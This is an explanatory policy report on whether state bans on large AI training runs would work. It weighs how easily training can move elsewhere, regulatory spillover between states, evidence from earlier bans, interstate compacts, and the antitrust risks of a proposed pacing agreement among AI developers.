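AI workers are much more concentrated in California. In November 2026, the San Francisco Bay Area had 14,939 of the 32,353 AI job openings in the United States, or 46%, according to the jobs site TrueUp (2026). New York City had another 17%. Openings are only a rough guide to where existing staff work. Company value is even more concentrated, with 91% of the market value of the world's private AI companies within an hour of San Francisco, according to *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026). That figure assigns a company's whole value to one place, even if its engineers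 and chips are elsewhere.

### How much training would a ban remove?

Suppose the fictional state of Franklin has 30% of the country's frontier training capacity and bans training above 10^26 operations. If developers move 80% of the banned work elsewhere, the lasting loss is the share the ban reaches times the share that doesn't move, or 30% × 20% = 6%.

Delay adds to the loss, because developers lose the full 30% until the work moves. If moving takes 18 months, they lose 30% for the first half of a three-year period and 6% for the second half, an average of 18%. If it takes three months, the average loss is 8%.

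Building a replacement data center is slow. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

But a developer may not need to build anything. Franklin's ban forbids large training runs but allows other uses of the chips. A company with data centers in Franklin and Virginia could move its training to Virginia and use its Franklin chips to answer customers' questions. Moving the necessary data and software might take only weeks.

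Developers can also rent computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Some of it would be unsuitable, because a large training run needs many chips with very fast connections between them. Still, a rich developer could outbid other customers, who would then bear part of the loss. Even competitors rent to each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

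A lasting loss of 6% would be small compared with the industry's growth. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, according to the same Epoch AI data. If total training capacity grew that fast, a 6% loss would set developers back about 19 days, and a 30% loss would set them back less than four months.

Averages can also be misleading, because the most capable model comes from whichever developer is ahead. If Franklin's ban disrupted only the second-placed company, the most capable models might still arrive on the same schedule. If it disrupted the leader, the delay would last at most until a competitor caught up.

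The effects of a ban in California would depend heavily on whether it covered only chips in the state or also people who direct training elsewhere. The percentages below are invented to show the difference.

| Ban | Capacity reached | Share that moves | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, training inside the state | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| California, training inside the state | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
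| California, also directing training elsewhere, if most teams leave | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| California, also directing training elsewhere, if half the work stays and stops | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Several states with most of the giant sites | 70% | 50% | 35% |

A California ban that covered only chips would achieve almost nothing. Covering people could make it matter a great deal, but would also make it somewhat harder to defend in court. Researchers have homes, families and other job offers, so a company that moved its training team to Nevada would lose some of them. But the leading companies already recruit in places such as Seattle and New York. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The same pressures would give a company strong reasons to move its training instead of giving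 it up.

### When companies follow one state's rule everywhere

The political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules from a large market to other places the "California effect". His main example was California's limits on car exhaust, which other states copied. According to *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Adams and colleagues, 2025), 17 states and the District of Columbia have adopted those limits. Together with California, they account for more than 40% of the American car market.

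Even a small state can sometimes change what companies do nationwide. In 2014 Vermont, with about 625,000 people, passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. General Mills, Mars and other large companies added labels across the country because separate packaging for Vermont would have cost more. Congress overrode the law in July 2016, the month it took effect.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has studied how European Union rules spread in the same way. She gives five conditions for this to happen. The market must be large, its government must be able to enforce the rule, and the rule must be stricter than those elsewhere. The thing it regulates must also be hard to move, and following one rule everywhere must be cheaper than following several. A training ban is strict, but it doesn't easily meet the other conditions.

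| Condition | Reporting duty | Sales ban | Training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | Developers want California's customers | Same | A developer can train elsewhere and still sell in California |
| Ability to enforce | Good against companies that sell in the state | Good against companies that sell in the state | Good only inside the state |
| Hard to move | Yes, because the customers stay | Yes, because the customers stay | No |
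| Cheaper to follow everywhere | Yes | Usually only for published weights | No |

Frontier developers already seem to treat state reporting duties as national rules. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB-1047, endorsed Illinois's safety law and published a governance framework on the day the Illinois House passed it. The company designed the framework to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Once a developer has written a safety report for one state, making it available in the others takes almost no extra work.

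A ban costs much more to follow everywhere than a reporting rule does. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from American customers, and 14% of that, or $2.8 billion, comes from California, matching the state's share of the US economy. The developer would willingly spend $5 million on reports to keep that business. If California instead banned the sale of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the developer could stop making them, but it would risk losing part of the other $17.2 billion to competitors. It would probably sell a smaller model in California and keep selling the larger one elsewhere.

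Manne and colleagues object that large states coerce companies into choosing between obeying their rules everywhere and leaving the state. This objection is persuasive when a company cannot cheaply make a separate product for that state, as with food labels or published model weights. This is awkward for campaigners because the rules most likely to spread are those that slow developers least.

### Evidence from other bans

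Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT is the best-known natural experiment on a ban involving AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot on April 1 over privacy concerns, and the block lasted until late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing Italians with people in Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the block and the four after it.

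Italians' overall output showed no significant change. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, perhaps because the early version had given them faulty code that they could not correct. However, Italians closed fewer user-reported problems in their software.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the 2024 paper, reported a 50% fall in output over two working days. That figure referred to new software releases, which only about one in 40 users with an organizational affiliation made on a given day. Broader measures of the same group's work showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper replaces this version and does not repeat the figure. *Beyond Code* (2025) disagrees with the 2024 paper's result and estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

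The evidence that Italians tried to get around the block is more consistent. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's internet traffic through another place, which makes it hard for websites to tell where the person is. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on the first working day than they would otherwise have been, and 21 points higher on average over the week, on a scale where 100 is the period's peak. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises people's locations, rose by about 9%.

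Italy banned the use of one product, and OpenAI could continue training in the United States. Italians could also use competing chatbots, so their behavior is poor evidence of how a developer would respond to a training ban. A programmer in Milan can use a VPN to appear to be in Paris, but a developer in Franklin would have to physically move its training run elsewhere.

State laws on pornography sites offer better evidence about release bans. Since January 2023, Louisiana and more than 20 other states have required such sites to check visitors' ages. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in those states with a weighted average of states without such a law. After three months, searches for the largest compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site had risen by 48.1% and searches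 for VPNs by 23.6%.

The researchers chose their main method before the analysis and then tried many alternatives, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), also reports that searches for the sites closely tracked estimated visits. But search data cannot show how many people kept using the same site through a VPN.

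Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used individuals' browsing records to study whether laws restricting access to adult sites reduced their use or moved it elsewhere. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were at sites that never restricted access. Of the 50 hours at restricted sites, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to unrestricted sites and 10 disappeared, so the total fell by 10%.

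The Franklin example also uses four-fifths, but the match is a coincidence. The browsing data do not support using that share for training, because switching websites takes seconds, while moving a training run takes chips, power and staff. A ban on releasing models is more like the website case. If American companies kept a large model out of Franklin, some residents would use a VPN and others would download a foreign model whose developer ignored the ban, so companies that obeyed would lose customers to those that did not.

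California's nuclear moratorium resembles a training ban more closely, because it stopped new production in the state but still let residents buy the product. In recent years California has imported between a fifth and a third of its electricity. Its utilities own about 27% of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, so Californians use nuclear power from a state that allowed a new plant.

This does not prove that the moratorium moved nuclear construction to Arizona. Work at Palo Verde began in 1976, the year California's moratorium started, so the utilities must have planned it earlier. American utilities also ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, even where the law allowed them. AI training should be easier to move than power generation, because electricity needs transmission lines to reach customers, while a finished model needs only an internet connection.

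Much of the debate over New York's order on data center permits has relied on forecasts. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes Sid Jha, who runs the climate risk company Arbol, as saying that data centers "will just move" to friendlier states. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned that they might go overseas. Both predictions are plausible, but neither man was reporting a measured effect. Measuring one would require following individual projects and comparing New York with similar states. Five months is also a short time for projects that take years to build.

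Similar caution applies to companies' stated reasons for moving. Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) reports that a large technology company cited Colorado's AI law as a concern when it decided to leave the state. The law had not taken effect, and leaving would not have exempted the company if it kept doing business in Colorado. The law may have affected the decision, but the company could also have had reasons it preferred not to mention.

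### What several states could do together

States could act together to reduce the share of training that moves. The simplest way is to pass matching laws, as California, New York and Illinois have nearly done for safety reports. All three also accept compliance with some equivalent federal standards in place of their own, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A state can copy another's law without permission and change its version later.

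Matching training bans in those three states would cover many of the industry's researchers but none of its three largest data centers, which are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas. Bans there would cover fewer of the researchers. States that host large data centers would lose jobs and tax revenue if they banned training, and each new ban would make it more profitable for the remaining states to stay out.

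A trigger law can ease a state's fear of acting alone, because it takes effect only after other states act. Connecticut passed one in 2013 for labels on genetically modified food, but it never took effect. It would have started once four other states, including one bordering Connecticut, had passed similar laws and the northeastern states among them had a combined population of more than 20 million. A trigger for a training ban could use a list of states with large data centers, but then one state's refusal might block the ban.

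States can also sign an interstate compact, a binding agreement between them. Article I of the Constitution requires the consent of Congress for any agreement or compact between states. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has applied this requirement only to agreements that increase the states' political power in a way that could interfere with federal supremacy.

In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Court let states run a joint tax commission without Congress's consent. The commission had no power that its members lacked individually, and they were free to reject its rules or leave. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Court doubted that matching banking laws in two New England states formed a compact. The states had no joint agency, neither law depended on the other state's action, and each state could repeal its own law. A trigger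 law would depend on other states' actions, but that alone probably would not make it a compact that needed consent.

A compact could solve some problems that matching laws leave. Member states could agree to collect each other's penalties, which courts otherwise often refuse to do, and to share inspectors who understand large training runs. They could also make leaving difficult, so that developers would not wait for the next governor to withdraw. But the more power they gave a joint agency, the more likely they would be to need Congress's consent. Congress normally consents through a measure that the president can veto, and President Trump almost certainly would. If Congress consented, the compact would have the force of federal law, which would remove most doubts about interference with interstate trade.

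### The proposed pacing agreement among developers

An agreement among the developers themselves could apply wherever they train models. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), dated September 3, 2026, called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and outsiders would be able to verify compliance. The statement came from the five sponsors of the state frontier AI laws: Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois.

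The statement has no legal force, because the five signed as individual legislators. They wrote that the framework should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, reports that their call came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. The legislators left it to the companies to decide on a compute threshold, an inspector and a penalty for breaking promises. The companies could reach a weak agreement or none.

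Even a strong agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did harm. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the damage to it. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a pacing agreement could look like a promise among competitors to limit output, which often falls into the first category.

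Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition. AI companies could reply that their models might harm people who never bought the product, and that competition does nothing to prevent such harm. This safety argument is better than the engineers', but courts might still tell the companies to take it to Congress.

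Holland & Knight distinguishes between companies agreeing to slow development and companies investing jointly in safety research while each sets its own schedule. The second is much safer legally but would not guarantee a slower pace.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on September 18, and they want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely executives' public remarks and press reports, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

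The plaintiffs rely heavily on the order of three statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These statements are good evidence that the companies were talking, but weaker evidence that they had agreed on a pace, since each company may lawfully decide to slow its own work, and companies may cooperate on safety without limiting what they build.

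*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for established companies to keep out new ones. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department invited the companies to discuss specific concerns, and the department was considering new guidance. That guidance could reassure companies about federal prosecution, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

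The executives have also made commitments that do not depend on a shared pace. Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a document with President Trump committing each company to four layers of control and audit, according to ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei went further in a second essay on pacing and proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its successors. A limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement among themselves.

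A state law could provide some of the same protection from antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not stop California from running a program that restricted raisin sales to raise prices. Later cases protect private companies that restrict competition under a state program, but only if the state has clearly adopted that policy and actively supervises the companies. A letter from five legislators meets neither condition. If Franklin passed a pacing law and had an agency approve each company's schedule, developers would have a strong defense for training inside Franklin. The defense would be much less certain for their work in Texas, where Franklin's officials have no authority to supervise them.
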